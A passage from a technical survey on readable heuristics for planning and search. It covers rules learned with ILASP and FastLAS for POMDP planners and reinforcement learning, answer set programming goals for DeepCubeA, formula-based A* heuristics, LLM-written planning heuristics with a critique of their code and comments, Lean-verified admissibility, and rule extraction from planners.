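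The gap between learned and human-made directives was even larger with Alpha, a solver that expands rules only when the search needs them. Without directives, Alpha solved none of the instances. It solved 3 with the learned directives and 58 with the human-made ones.

Learning these rules did at least take very little data. Comploi-Taupe points out that a neural heuristic for graph colouring used 210,000 instances, compared with four here. Duca proposes fine-tuning a language model on a solver's guesses in Sokoban and the Tower of Hanoi. Solvers ignore the meaning of atom names, and Duca hopes the model can use it. The project has no results yet, and its model would output a sequence of guesses for one instance rather than general rules that a person could check.

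### Advice for an agent that cannot see everything

An agent often has to act without knowing the exact state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In the benchmark rocksample, an agent moves on a grid with rocks in known positions, but it doesn't know which rocks are valuable. The agent earns 10 points for sampling a valuable rock, loses 10 for sampling a worthless one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid on the right. It can also check a rock from a distance, and the reading is more reliable close up.

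The planner POMCP chooses each action by simulating many possible futures. At a point it has already explored, it tries the action a with the largest value of

V(a) + c · √(log N / N(a)),

where V(a) is the average return after a, N is the number of simulations so far, N(a) is the number that tried a, and c is a constant. The square root favours actions with few trials. Beyond the explored part, POMCP normally acts at random, which is called a rollout.

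Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024), in *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs*, learned rules to improve both kinds of choice. They ran POMCP without rules 1,000 times on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks and kept the 492 runs with above-average returns. Each of the 8,487 steps in these runs became an example. It includes the action the agent took, excludes the alternatives, and has the features of the current belief as its context. Unlike in the house study, a rule that recommends too much therefore fails examples. ILASP needed about six minutes to find the rules. Three of them, with some conditions reordered, are:

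```
sample(R) :- target(R), not sampled(R), guess(R,V), V >= 90,
             dist(R,D), D <= 0.
check(R)  :- target(R), not sampled(R), guess(R,V), V <= 50.
exit      :- guess(R,V), V <= 40, not sampled(R),
             num_sampled(N), N >= 25.
```

Here guess(R,V) means rock R is valuable with V% probability, and target(R) means the agent is heading for R. The agent should sample its target rock when it is standing on that rock and is at least 90% sure the rock is valuable. It should leave once it has sampled a quarter of the rocks and at least one of the others looks poor.

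Meli and colleagues describe the exit rule differently, saying that it applies when at least a quarter of the rocks are *unsampled*. The discrepancy matters because they rewrote the rules in C++ for speed and did not run them in an ASP solver, so an inspector would need to compare that code with the printed rules.

The planner uses the rules only as advice. In the explored part of the search, a recommended action starts as if it had already done well in ten simulations. In a rollout, its weight is the share of examples that its rule covers, which apparently ranges from 57% to 85%, and every other action gets the smallest of these shares. If the rules recommend only one of ten possible actions, a check whose rule covers 85% of the examples, its probability is 0.85 / (0.85 + 9 · 0.57), or 14%, and each other action has 9.5%. Even this slight bias helps, probably because it applies at every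 step of thousands of rollouts.

### How the learned advice compares

On the training grid, POMCP with the rules needed only 1,024 simulations per step to match its performance with 32,768 simulations and no rules. That reduced the time per step from about 1 second to 0.1 seconds. The rules also raised the average return from 9.8 to 14.0 on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks. Handcrafted guidance reached 16.3 but took 34 seconds per step instead of 16. It may have done better partly because it counts how often the agent has checked a rock, whereas the learned rules use only the current belief. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) extends the approach to actions that continue over several steps.

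Meli and colleagues also tested the rules in DESPOT, a planner that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the achievable return. The lower bound is the estimated return from following the rules. Because no policy can do better than the best one, bad rules make this bound loose but, apart from sampling error, not false. When the goal is to minimize cost, following a policy gives an upper bound on the lowest possible remaining cost, whereas an admissible heuristic never exceeds that cost.

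Pocman, a version of Pac-Man with limited vision, gave mixed results. ILASP learned a single rule:

```
move(C) :- not wall(C), ghost(C,D,V), V <= 50, D <= 6.
```

The learned rule recommends any direction that has no wall and is unlikely to have a ghost nearby. It does not take food into account, although eating food is the point of the game. With POMCP, neither this rule nor handcrafted guidance made a clear difference. With DESPOT and an uninformative upper bound, the average return on the small map was 53.4 with the learned rule and 51.5 with handcrafted guidance. On a larger map, it was 64.9 with the learned rule and 71.3 with handcrafted guidance. A default policy that always takes the same action scored 2.7 on the small map and −8.6 on the larger one, but it is a very weak baseline.

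The comparison with a neural network covers only rocksample. Training the network took about 20,000 practice runs and 1.5 hours, while learning the rules took 1,000 runs and 0.3 hours, including the time to generate the runs. The planners with rules mostly earned more reward than the network on larger grids, although POMCP with rules fell behind it on grids of 18 × 18 and above with four rocks. Meli and colleagues acknowledge that the planners, unlike the network, could simulate the problem before every move, so the experiment compares rules plus search with a network alone. It would be fairer to compare the rules with a network that guides the same rollouts.

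### When the advice is wrong

To test the effect of bad rules, Meli and colleagues learned new ones from runs with only 1,024 simulations per step. These rules chose targets by distance alone, regardless of their likely value. With the usual weighting, POMCP performed almost as well as without rules. When the researchers set the probability of all other actions in rollouts to zero, POMCP's performance collapsed. DESPOT also performed worse, unless it had an informative upper bound.

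Readable rules also helped to explain a strange result. Rules learned from 40% of the runs worked better than rules learned from 20% or 60%. The two worse sets contain this rule:

```
target(R) :- guess(R,V), not sampled(R), V <= 80.
```

The rule sets an upper limit on the probability that a rock is valuable but no lower limit, so the agent may head for rocks that are almost certainly worthless. Meli and colleagues found this by reading the rules, which they could not have done with a neural network.

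But the better set contains an obvious error that they don't discuss. Its rule for moving south tests the target's east-west position:

```
south :- target(R), delta_x(R,D), D <= 0.
```

The paper reports that the rule differs from the final version by 80%, which matches these conditions exactly, so this isn't a misprint. A set of rules can therefore outperform the alternatives and still contain a rule that makes no sense, because the planner's simulations compensate for it.

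### Learning rules while the agent trains

The rules in the rocksample study come from a finished planner, but rules can also help an agent that is still learning by trial and error. Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025), in *Online Inductive Learning from Answer Sets for Efficient Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, tried this with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Their agent played Pac-Man, exploring in 5% of its steps and otherwise choosing the action with the highest estimate. After every 100 games, FastLAS learned new rules from the best three to five games, and the agent then favoured the recommended actions when it explored. On the larger map, the average return doubled and computing time rose by about 25%.

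FastLAS minimises the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example they fail to cover. Here the penalty was the total reward of the game the example came from. Ignoring one step from a game with a total reward of 500 added as much to the total as 500 extra atoms, so fitting the highest-scoring games mattered far more than keeping the rules short.

Rules learned from an agent's best games may leave out conditions that keep it safe. *Towards neurosymbolic RL via inductive learning of answer set programs*, an earlier workshop paper, gives three rules that cover 84% of the examples from such games. One recommends moving towards nearby food if there is no wall and the ghosts are far enough away. The other two recommend moving towards food one step away or a power capsule within four steps, regardless of walls and ghosts. Fatal moves are presumably rare in the best five games out of a hundred,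 so the examples gave little evidence that these two rules needed a condition about ghosts. Covering 84% of these examples also doesn't mean that the rules match the agent's behaviour in 84% of all states. Veronese (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, notes that the field still lacks principled ways to measure how faithfully such rules describe a neural policy.

Rules from small problems can also speed up learning on larger ones. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took rules that other researchers had learned on a 5 × 5 grid with one key and one door. One of them recommends picking up a key if it has the same colour as the door and the agent isn't carrying anything. They used the rules to train a deep Q-network on larger grids with more keys. The rules affect exploration, and they also change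 the agent's ordinary choices, because the program multiplies each estimate Q(s, a) by

1 + ε · w(a).

Here ε is the current exploration rate, and the weight w(a) is ρ for recommended actions and 1 − ρ for others, before normalisation. With ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the unnormalised factors are 1.24 and 1.06. A recommended action therefore ranks above the best alternative unless its estimate is more than about 15% lower. The method only makes sense for positive estimates, since a larger factor makes a negative estimate lower. The true values in these tasks are never negative, but in a task with penalties the formula could push the agent away from the recommended action.

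On 8 × 8 grids with two or four keys, the average return was more than twice that of the plain network, and the rules added at most 5% to the training time. Performance fell when the agent trusted the rules too much (ρ close to 1), and also when ρ was 0.5 or less. On a 16 × 16 grid with four keys, every method did badly. The trained agent is still a neural network, so the rules describe the advice it received and not necessarily what it learned.

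### A readable goal for an unreadable heuristic

DeepCubeA learns the distance to one fixed goal, so a new goal requires a new network. Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal removed this restriction with DeepCubeA_g in *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*. Its network computes h(s, G), an estimate of the cost from state s to the nearest state in a set G of goal states. G contains every state that satisfies all the atoms in a given list, where an atom is a statement such as "there is a red sticker at position 12".

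To create a training example, the program takes a random walk from a random state, represents the final state as a set of atoms and deletes some of them at random. The remaining atoms are the goal. The program computes the training targets the same way DeepCubeA does.

A user can then describe a goal in ASP without listing any states. These rules, with clearer variable names, define the solved cube:

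```
face_same(Face) :- face_col(Face, Colour),
                   #count{Piece : onface(Piece, Colour, Face)} = 9.
canon           :- #count{Face : face_same(Face)} = 6.
```

A face is uniform if nine of its pieces show the colour of its centre, and the cube is solved if all six faces are uniform. Clingo turns a specification into a set of atoms, and the program removes the unnecessary ones. A* then uses the network's estimates to search for a matching state.

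Negation complicates this. Suppose the goal is "no red sticker on the white face". The empty set of atoms satisfies it, because ASP treats anything unproved as false. But every state matches the empty set, including states with red stickers on the white face. The program therefore checks the final state against the specification. If the check fails, it has clingo find a larger set of atoms and searches again. If A* finds no path, the program excludes that set and tries another.

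The final check ensures that any returned path ends in a goal state, however bad the network is, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the path's length. For the standard goal, DeepCubeA_g solved all 1,000 test cubes but found a shortest path for only 35.0%, compared with DeepCubeA's 60.3%. On the 24-puzzle, the share fell from 97.0% to 55.2%, so flexibility seems to make the solver less likely to find a shortest path.

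With ASP goals, the program reached all five cube patterns in every test. A cross on all six faces took 13.1 moves on average, while the solved cube took 24.4. The solved cube also has these crosses, so the network evidently guided the search to closer states that have them. Another pattern, with cup shapes on four faces, required an average of 42.5 sets of atoms and more than six minutes of search. Agostinelli and colleagues suspect that many of these sets described cubes that no sequence of moves can reach.

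In Sokoban, the program failed to form the boxes into a larger box in 12% of tests and failed to surround the agent with boxes in 23%. Some of these levels clearly had too little room. But the program also bans a set of atoms if A* fails within 50 iterations, so a misleading estimate could lead it to rule out a reachable goal. The specification doesn't help distinguish these cases.

### Searching for a state that breaks a property

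An ASP solver can help audit learned rules as well as run them. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) describes a common pattern for ASP programs: choice rules generate candidates, ordinary rules define the problem, and constraints eliminate unwanted candidates. For an audit, the candidates are states, the ordinary rules include the learned ones, and the constraints eliminate every state in which the desired property holds, so any remaining answer set is a counterexample.

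Take the exit rule from rocksample, and suppose it should never fire while a rock that is at least 90% likely to be valuable remains unsampled. Meli and colleagues didn't run such a check, but it takes only a few lines for four rocks:

```
rock(1..4).
prob(0;10;20;30;40;50;60;70;80;90;100).
1 { guess(R,V) : prob(V) } 1 :- rock(R).
{ sampled(R) } :- rock(R).
num_sampled(25*K) :- K = #count { R : sampled(R) }.
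```

exit   :- guess(R,V), V <= 40, not sampled(R),
          num_sampled(N), N >= 25.
missed :- guess(R,V), V >= 90, not sampled(R).

:- not exit.
:- not missed.
```

The choice rules give each rock one probability and allow any set of rocks to be already sampled. The last two lines keep only the states in which the exit rule fires and a promising rock remains. In one such state, the agent has sampled rock 1, rock 2 has a probability of 40% and rock 3 has a probability of 90%. Rock 2 alone makes the exit rule fire, regardless of rock 3.

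Whether this is a mistake depends on both the rule and the property. If rock 3 is far away, leaving at once may be right, because later rewards count for less. A counterexample may also be a state that never occurs in practice, unless the auditor adds constraints to exclude such states.

If the solver finds no answer set, the result is stronger than any number of successful tests because it would cover all 234,256 combinations of probabilities and sampled rocks in this example. But it would apply only to four rocks and to probabilities in steps of ten. Larger problems quickly require much more computation, since a rule with v variables that each range over N objects can have N^v instances.

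The same method works for directives, where it would immediately find a cabinet that the house rules tell the solver to make both high and small. It can also check a goal specification for states that the user did not intend. It cannot check DeepCubeA_g's estimates, because they come from the network's weights, not from rules that clingo can read.

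## Formulas and program code as heuristics

An algebraic formula or a short program can return a cost directly, without a separate set of rules for each cost. Formulas suit grid maps, where a few coordinates describe a state. Program code can express almost any calculation, and language models can now write a heuristic in minutes.

### Searching for a short formula

In *Portability and Explainability of Synthesized Formula-based Heuristics*, Bulitko, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for formulas that guide A* on video-game maps. Each map is a grid of open and blocked cells. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and each move adds 1 to the path length. The agent is at (x, y), the goal is at (xg, yg), and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between them. A formula can combine these six quantities with constants from 1.0 to 10.0, using addition, subtraction, multiplication,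 division, max, min, square, square root, absolute value and negation.

The search keeps one formula as its champion and mutates it to produce candidates. It tests the candidates on nine path problems, then tests the best of them on 100. That candidate replaces the champion if it scores better, or occasionally if it scores slightly worse, which helps the search to escape from dead ends. The score, where lower is better, is

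(expansions with the formula) / (expansions with the weighted Manhattan distance) + 0.001 · (size of the formula).

The comparison holds solution quality equal. Size is the number of symbols in the formula. For example, max(Δx, Δy)² has four symbols (the two distances, the max and the square). The penalty for size is mild, since ten extra symbols are worth adding if they save more than 1% of the baseline's expansions.

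Bulitko and colleagues ran this search 160 times for each of 12 maps. The best formula for each map needed between 27% and 50% of the baseline's expansions. The raw formulas were harder to read than the printed ones, which they simplified by hand.

### Why a worse estimate can search less

Variants of max(Δx, Δy)² turned up often, although its values are far from the true distances. In one problem on the map den000d, the start is 391 columns and 15 rows from the goal, and the shortest path takes 652 moves. The formula gives 391² = 152,881, which is 234 times the true distance, while the weighted Manhattan distance gives about 527. Yet A* expanded 8,608 states with the formula and found a path of 668 moves, compared with 39,799 states and a path of 666 moves with the weighted Manhattan distance.

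Over about 40,000 problems on this map, A* with the formula expanded 1,767 states on average, while the baseline expanded 6,018. Both found paths about 2% longer than the shortest.

Bulitko and colleagues explain the effect on a small grid. The layout below fits all the values and counts they report. Walls are marked #, and every path has to pass through the cell marked *. The other two grids show f = g + h for each cell:

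```
layout            Manhattan         max(Δx, Δy)²
.  .  .  #  G     5  5  5  #  7     17  11   7  #  7
S  .  .  #  .     5  5  5  #  7     16  10   6  #  7
.  .  *  .  .     7  7  7  7  7     17  11   7  8  9
```

With the Manhattan distance, A* expands all six cells with an f of 5 before it tries the way round the wall, and it expands ten cells overall. With the formula, it expands eight and skips the two in the upper left corner. No weight on the Manhattan distance would have avoided these two, because they have a lower g than the cell marked * and their h is no higher.

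With the square, one step east from S lowers h from 16 to 9, while a step north or south leaves it at 16, so A* goes straight east until it hits the wall. There, a step along the wall leaves h at 4, while a step back west would raise it to 9, so A* follows the wall until it finds the gap. Without the square, a step east lowers h by only 1, which the cost of the move cancels out, so the cells have similar f-values and A* expands 12 of them.

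An estimate can therefore be far from the true cost and still rank the right states first. A search that minimised the error against h* would have rejected this formula.

However, the search does not always find the best formula. For den000d itself, it returned Δy + 44.9 · max(Δx, Δy), which needs 36% of the baseline's expansions. Judging by the averages above, the shorter max(Δx, Δy)² would need only 29%.

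### What a reader can prove about a formula

A formula often allows a proof in a line or two. Another one that the search produced is

h = Δy + max(6.6Δy, 7.7Δx).

The larger of two non-negative numbers is at most their sum, and no path on the grid is shorter than the Manhattan distance. Therefore

h ≤ Δy + 6.6Δy + 7.7Δx ≤ 7.7(Δx + Δy) ≤ 7.7h*.

If a heuristic overestimates by at most a factor w, A* is guaranteed to return a path that costs at most w times the optimum. For h, w is 7.7. No smaller w holds for h, because h is exactly 7.7 times the true cost when the goal lies in the same row with no wall in between.

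The same argument gives max(Δx, Δy)² ≤ max(Δx, Δy) · h*. In the long problem on den000d, this bound guarantees only that the path is at most a few hundred times as long as the shortest path. The actual path was 2.5% longer than the shortest.

For the formula max(Δx, Δy) · xg + Δy, Bulitko and colleagues derive a factor of xg + 1. The guarantee therefore depends on the goal's column number, so mirroring the map would change the guarantee without changing the length of any path. This dependence is obvious from the formula but would not be obvious from a network's weights.

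A reader can also find outright faults. This is the formula for the map den501d:

h = max( yg / (y − 8.3) · Δy, Δx )²

In rows 1 to 8, y − 8.3 is negative, so the max equals Δx and h does not depend on the vertical distance. A cell in row 5 that is in the goal's column gets the value 0, even if the goal is 100 rows away. In row 9, the factor on Δy jumps to yg / 0.7. Perhaps few of the training problems passed through the top rows. The formula still needed only 45% of the baseline's expansions on its own map, and a later search selected it again for a different map.

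That later search could use the 12 earlier formulas as building blocks. One result, max(max(f1/f6, f5) + Δx, f7), looks short but is long when f1, f5, f6 and f7 are written out. Predicate reuse had the same drawback in the 8-puzzle programs. The formulas also worked on maps from a different game, where searches using them needed 53% to 67% of the baseline's expansions on average.

Short formulas can perform at least as well as less readable models. *Synthesizing Priority Planning Formulae for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2023) used a similar search to find formulas that decide which of several agents should plan its path first. These formulas beat earlier machine-learning methods on success rate, run time and solution quality.

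### Asking a language model for code

Few domains have features as convenient as Δx and Δy. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write a Python heuristic for each domain instead. Their prompt contains:

- the domain in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, with the smallest and largest training instances
- the domains Gripper and Logistics, each with an instance and a finished heuristic as an example
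- samples of how the planner Pyperplan represents states, and some of its code
- a checklist of common mistakes, such as returning 0 for a state that is not a goal

The instructions also allow an inadmissible heuristic. The checklist requires a docstring (a comment at the top of the code) with the assumptions and a step-by-step explanation.

The model answers the same prompt 25 times. A script then runs each resulting heuristic on the training instances with greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest heuristic value and ignores the cost of reaching it. The script keeps the heuristic that solves the most instances and breaks ties by speed.

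The test covered eight domains with 90 instances each, most of them much larger than the training instances. In Blocksworld, for example, training stopped at 29 blocks and the test went up to 488. The main conventional competitor was h^FF, which solves a simplified problem where facts never become false and counts the actions. The table also includes a heuristic learned from Weisfeiler-Leman features:

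| Heuristic | Planner | Solved, out of 720 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan (Python) | 373 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Pyperplan | 305 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pyperplan | 296 |
| Written by DeepSeek V3 | Pyperplan | 283 |
| h^FF | Pyperplan | 243 |
| Written by a small distilled version of R1 | Pyperplan | 214 |
| Learned from Weisfeiler-Leman features | Fast Downward (C++) | 371 |
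| h^FF | Fast Downward | 295 |

The R1 heuristics lead the C++ version of h^FF because of their results in Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport. They solved no more instances than h^FF in any of the other five domains. Model usage for all the experiments cost about $7, and the models are now old.

### One generated heuristic, line by line

R1's Blocksworld heuristic fills 98 lines, including the docstring. In this domain, an arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, and lifting a block and setting it down are separate actions. Without the code that reads the state, the calculation amounts to this:

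```
1  h = 0
2  if held in goal:
3      h = h + 1
4  for block in goal:
5      if block != held and below[block] != goal[block]:
6          h = h + 2 * (blocks_above(block) + 1)
```

Lines 2 and 3 add 1 if the arm is holding a block that the goal mentions, because the arm still has to set it down. The original uses a condition with four comparisons here to check that the held block is not in its goal position. This condition is always true, because a held block is never in its goal position.

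Line 4 goes through the blocks in the goal. Line 5 compares what is under each block with what should be there. If they differ, line 6 adds 2 for the block and 2 for every block on top of it, since each needs lifting and setting down.

A reader can soon see that line 6 counts some blocks repeatedly. For a tower of n blocks that should all end up on the table, the true cost is 2(n − 1), but the heuristic returns n(n − 1) because it counts the top block again for every misplaced block beneath it. For three blocks, it returns 6 instead of 4. The heuristic overestimates by a factor of n/2, so no fixed w bounds the overestimate for the whole domain.

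Line 5 has a less obvious flaw. Suppose block A is on B, both B and C are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The heuristic treats A as correctly placed, although A has to be moved off B and later put back. It returns 4, but the true cost is 6. When the arm lifts A, the value drops to 3. The arm can then put A on the table, on C or back on B, and each choice raises the value to 4. A program that only moves to states with lower values would get stuck after lifting A. Greedy best-first search can continue because it keeps the other states in its queue.

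The heuristic for Spanner, where a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts, returns infinity unless there is a worker named "bob", a name R1 had seen in the example instances. The docstring lists this assumption, so in this case the comment helps a reader. A symmetry test like the one with mirrored cubes would also expose the fault, because renaming the objects in an instance doesn't change any true cost.

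### Comments are not evidence

In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) present it as an advantage of code that people can inspect, debug and test it. They describe planning problems in Rust and have a language model write the heuristic in Rust too. This lets them handle problems that are hard to express in PDDL, such as a version of Pac-Man and a search for large twin primes.

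With GPT-4.1, the planner solved 247 of 360 numeric planning instances, compared with 217 for the best single conventional heuristic. A combination of six conventional heuristics, chosen with hindsight on the same instances, solved 295.

Reading the code did help explain some failures. In the TPP domain, about half of the heuristics from Anthropic's models included full shortest-path algorithms, which were so slow that the search ran out of time after a few thousand expansions. With a much simpler distance estimate, the search solved 16 of the 20 instances.

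Other parts of the code are hard to explain. Tuisov and colleagues note that the heuristics often add up several penalties with guessed coefficients. A reader can see each coefficient but can't find a reason for its value, much as with a network's weights.

The compiler rejected 30% of GPT-4.1's programs for errors, but it cannot check whether a heuristic's estimates are good. In the best configuration, the planner requests up to ten new heuristics while solving an instance, so nobody could read them before the planner uses them.

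In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) asked the model for more explanation. In hierarchical planning, a domain also includes methods for breaking a large task into smaller ones, and a heuristic estimates the cost of the remaining tasks. The prompt requires the model to start the file with comments listing two or three lower bounds on this cost, each with a one-line justification.

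With one model and one search algorithm fixed in advance for each domain, the planner solved 143 of 180 instances. With two conventional heuristics, the same planner solved 132 and 130. Choosing the best model and algorithm for each instance in hindsight would have raised the total to 155.

The code comments were less reliable than the search. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a heuristic for Depots, where trucks and hoists move stacked crates. Its comments give a lower bound of two actions for each crate that is in the way, one to lift it and one to load it. But the code counts four in its estimate for pending tasks, and the figure is described as "conservative" in a comment beside that line.

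Suppose a crate must go onto a surface at the same place, and one other crate covers that surface. The figures in the comments add up to 4, but the code returns at least 6. This discrepancy did no harm in the experiment, where the heuristic solved all 30 Depots instances. But a user who trusted the comments and ran A* with this heuristic would have had no guarantee of getting shortest plans.

A Depots heuristic written by Gemini 2.5 Pro contains a sensible-looking calculation of the cost of each method, but it looks up the method in a field that the planner's search nodes don't have. A safety check catches the missing field and returns 0, so the heuristic is 0 in every state and the search is blind.

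This fault is hard to find by reading the heuristic's code, which contains no sign that the field is missing. Printing a few values would reveal it. The automatic selection missed it because it used only the smallest instance, which a blind search can solve. Mostly because of this fault, 44 Depots candidates expanded the same number of nodes as each other on every instance.

The amount of code is also a problem. Meneguzzi and colleagues generated 928 candidates, of which 482 solved at least one instance. Claude's Depots heuristic alone relies on at least seven helper functions, and a reader has to follow them all to predict its value.

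### Repairing code with counterexamples

Program code makes it easy to search for counterexamples automatically. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) check whether a heuristic is direct. The check covers the states that can be reached from the initial state by repeatedly moving to successors with lower values. The heuristic is direct if every non-goal state among them has a successor with a still lower value, and none of these moves leads to a dead end. Hill climbing, which moves to a better successor at each step, then always reaches the goal without a queue. R1's Blocksworld heuristic fails this test in the example with A, B and C.

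A program explores the improving moves in each training instance. When it finds a state without a better successor, it stops and sends that state, its value and its successors' values to the model. The model then writes a new version.

In one case, the goal was to swap two blocks that each sat on top of another block. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first heuristic gave the starting state a value of 4. It added a penalty for two blocks in each other's way only once the arm was holding one of them, so both possible moves raised the value to 5. The final version detected the conflict in the starting state and returned 6, and either move lowered the value to 5.

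This took an average of 3.4 candidates per domain instead of 25. Hill climbing with the repaired heuristics solved an average of 623.3 of 900 test instances over three runs. The earlier method of choosing from 25 candidates, with the same model and greedy best-first search, solved 573. In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once, and the other failures were timeouts.

The check covers only the training instances, however, so it doesn't prove that the heuristic is direct in the whole domain. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that free-form Python is harder to interpret and verify than more restricted representations, and they suggest theorem provers as a next step.

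### Proofs in place of comments

Five months later, the same three researchers and a colleague took that step for admissibility in *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the heuristic and a proof that it never overestimates. Both are in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs, and Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof. The proof is about the same code that the planner runs.

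The model has to prove that the heuristic h is 0 at every goal and consistent, meaning that no action lowers h by more than the action's cost. The value of h at the start of a plan therefore can't exceed the plan's total cost.

The heuristic for Miconic, where a lift carries passengers to their floors, is short enough to check by hand:

h = 2W + R + F.

W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number riding, and F is the number of floors the lift still has to visit, not counting the current one. Every action costs 1:

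- Moving the lift reaches at most one needed floor, so F falls by at most 1.
- When a passenger boards, W falls by 1 and R rises by 1, so h falls by 1.
- When a passenger gets off at the destination, R falls by 1, and so does h.

At the goal, all three numbers are 0, so h is admissible. A reader can also work out that h misses repeat visits to a floor. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to 3, and another wants to go from 3 to 2. Here h = 2 · 2 + 0 + 2 = 6, but the shortest plan has seven actions because the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice.

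The model produced a heuristic with a valid proof for each of the 13 domains tested, taking an average of about 70 minutes and costing about $17 per domain. On 900 instances from ten of these domains, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281, while the leading conventional planner, Scorpion, solved 221. Much of the difference comes from the Spanner domain, without which LeanPlan solved 209 instances and Scorpion 191. Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains.

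The proof may rely on assumptions about the instances, for example that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before each search and does not use the heuristic if any of them fails, which happened on three of 1,170 test instances. The checks also revealed an error in an official training instance, which listed a tile as both occupied and clear.

This removes the need to trust the model's comments, but the proof doesn't cover the compiler, the program that reads PDDL or the Lean definitions of what PDDL means. It also can't show that an instance is unsolvable when LeanPlan finds no plan. So far, the method handles only domains in which every action costs 1.

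In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), the language model writes a Python program that selects the simplified problems from which the planner builds its lookup tables. Because the program does not compute h itself, the heuristic is admissible whatever the program selects, and no separate proof is needed. Similarly, the network in Barral and colleagues' system could choose bad cost shares without causing an overestimate.

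## Extracting rules from a trained network or planner

In LeanPlan and the 8-puzzle programs, the readable code is itself the heuristic. The alternative is to keep a fast but opaque network or planner and learn rules that describe what it does. How much an inspector can conclude from these rules depends on their fidelity, meaning how often their output matches that of the network or planner.

### One graph for a whole puzzle

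Agostinelli's group at the University of South Carolina tried rule extraction before learning heuristics as logic programs. AIhub's *How explainable artificial intelligence can help humans innovate* (2021) explains the motivation. Anyone can watch the group's program solve a Rubik's Cube on a website, but few people would learn to solve one that way because the program can't show the logic behind its moves.

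A year later, Agostinelli, Panta and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Pathfinding for Inscrutable Planners with Inductive Logic Programming*, proposed the explainable pathfinding graph, or e-graph. Each node is a logic program that defines a set of states. Each edge is a macro-action, a fixed sequence of actions that leads from those states to a part of the puzzle the graph already covers. The method builds the graph outwards from the goal:

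1. It starts with a node for the solved states.
2. A planner solves some sampled states, and the method takes macro-actions from the solutions.
3. The method applies each macro-action to states outside the graph. A state is a positive example if the macro-action leads into the graph, and a negative example otherwise.
4. Popper learns a condition that separates the two groups, and this condition becomes a new node.
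5. The method chooses its additions greedily to keep the total length of all macro-actions small.

The test case was the Towers of Hanoi with three disks. A move takes the top disk from one peg to another, but never onto a smaller disk. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so there are 27 states. Suppose the goal is to have all the disks on the right peg, and the graph already covers the three states in which the medium and large disks are there. When the medium disk is on the left and the large disk is on the right, the macro-action "move a disk from the left peg to the right peg" leads into the graph only if the small disk is in the middle. If the small disk is on the right, the move is illegal. If it is on top of the medium disk, the move shifts the small disk instead of the medium one. Popper therefore needs a condition on the small disk's position.

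Letting macro-actions end anywhere in the graph makes the explanation much shorter. The shortest solutions for the 26 unsolved states have 126 moves in total when written out separately. If macro-actions can lead into an existing graph, one move per state is enough, and some states can share a node.

Agostinelli and colleagues compressed the learned graph from 15 nodes to 12, and then to a three-node summary based on the largest disk, presumably with one case for each peg. This summary is easy to remember, but a reader still needs the lower levels of the hierarchy to learn how to move the smaller disks out of the way.

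The planner in this test was breadth-first search, which isn't opaque, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can explain a neural planner. The method uses only the planner's solutions, so it would produce the same graph for two planners that reached the same solutions in different ways. The graph therefore explains how to solve the puzzle, not how the planner works.

An e-graph is closer to a policy than to a heuristic. Adding up the lengths of the macro-actions from a state to the goal gives the length of an actual path, which is at least the true cost-to-go. An admissible heuristic never exceeds the true cost-to-go, so this sum is admissible only when the path is optimal.

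The group only discussed extending the work to the Rubik's Cube. DeepCubeA would supply the solutions, with help from hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts as DeepXube does. A program can check every learned condition exhaustively on 27 states but not on the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹, so errors in some conditions could go unnoticed.

Some evidence suggests that readable macro-actions exist for the cube. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020) describes a search for macro-actions that change only a small part of the state. One macro-action it found for the cube swaps three edge-corner pairs and keeps each pair together. In the Towers of Hanoi, the macro-actions move whole stacks of disks. These examples suggest that total length may be the wrong measure of simplicity for the cube. A long sequence that affects six pieces could be easier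 to understand than a short one that scrambles half the cube.

### A logical network that corrects a heuristic

Instead of extracting logic afterwards, one can build it into the learner. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, did this with neural logic machines. The input for a predicate such as on(X, Y) is a table with a row and a column for each block, and a 1 wherever the fact holds. Each layer computes new tables with three operations:

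- Expand adds an argument, for example by turning a table about single blocks into one about pairs.
- Reduce removes an argument by taking the maximum, which corresponds to "there is some Y such that on(X, Y)".
- Compose combines tables, with their arguments in every order, using the same weights for all objects.

Since the weights don't depend on the number of objects, a network trained on two to six blocks can also run on 50.

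The network learns a correction to a conventional heuristic h. Reinforcement learning usually discounts each later step by a factor γ below 1, so Gehring and colleagues first convert h to a discounted cost:

h_γ(s) = 1 + γ + … + γ^(h(s) − 1) = (1 − γ^h(s)) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, an estimate of three moves becomes 2.71. Each move from s to s′ then earns the reward

−1 + h_γ(s) − γ · h_γ(s′).

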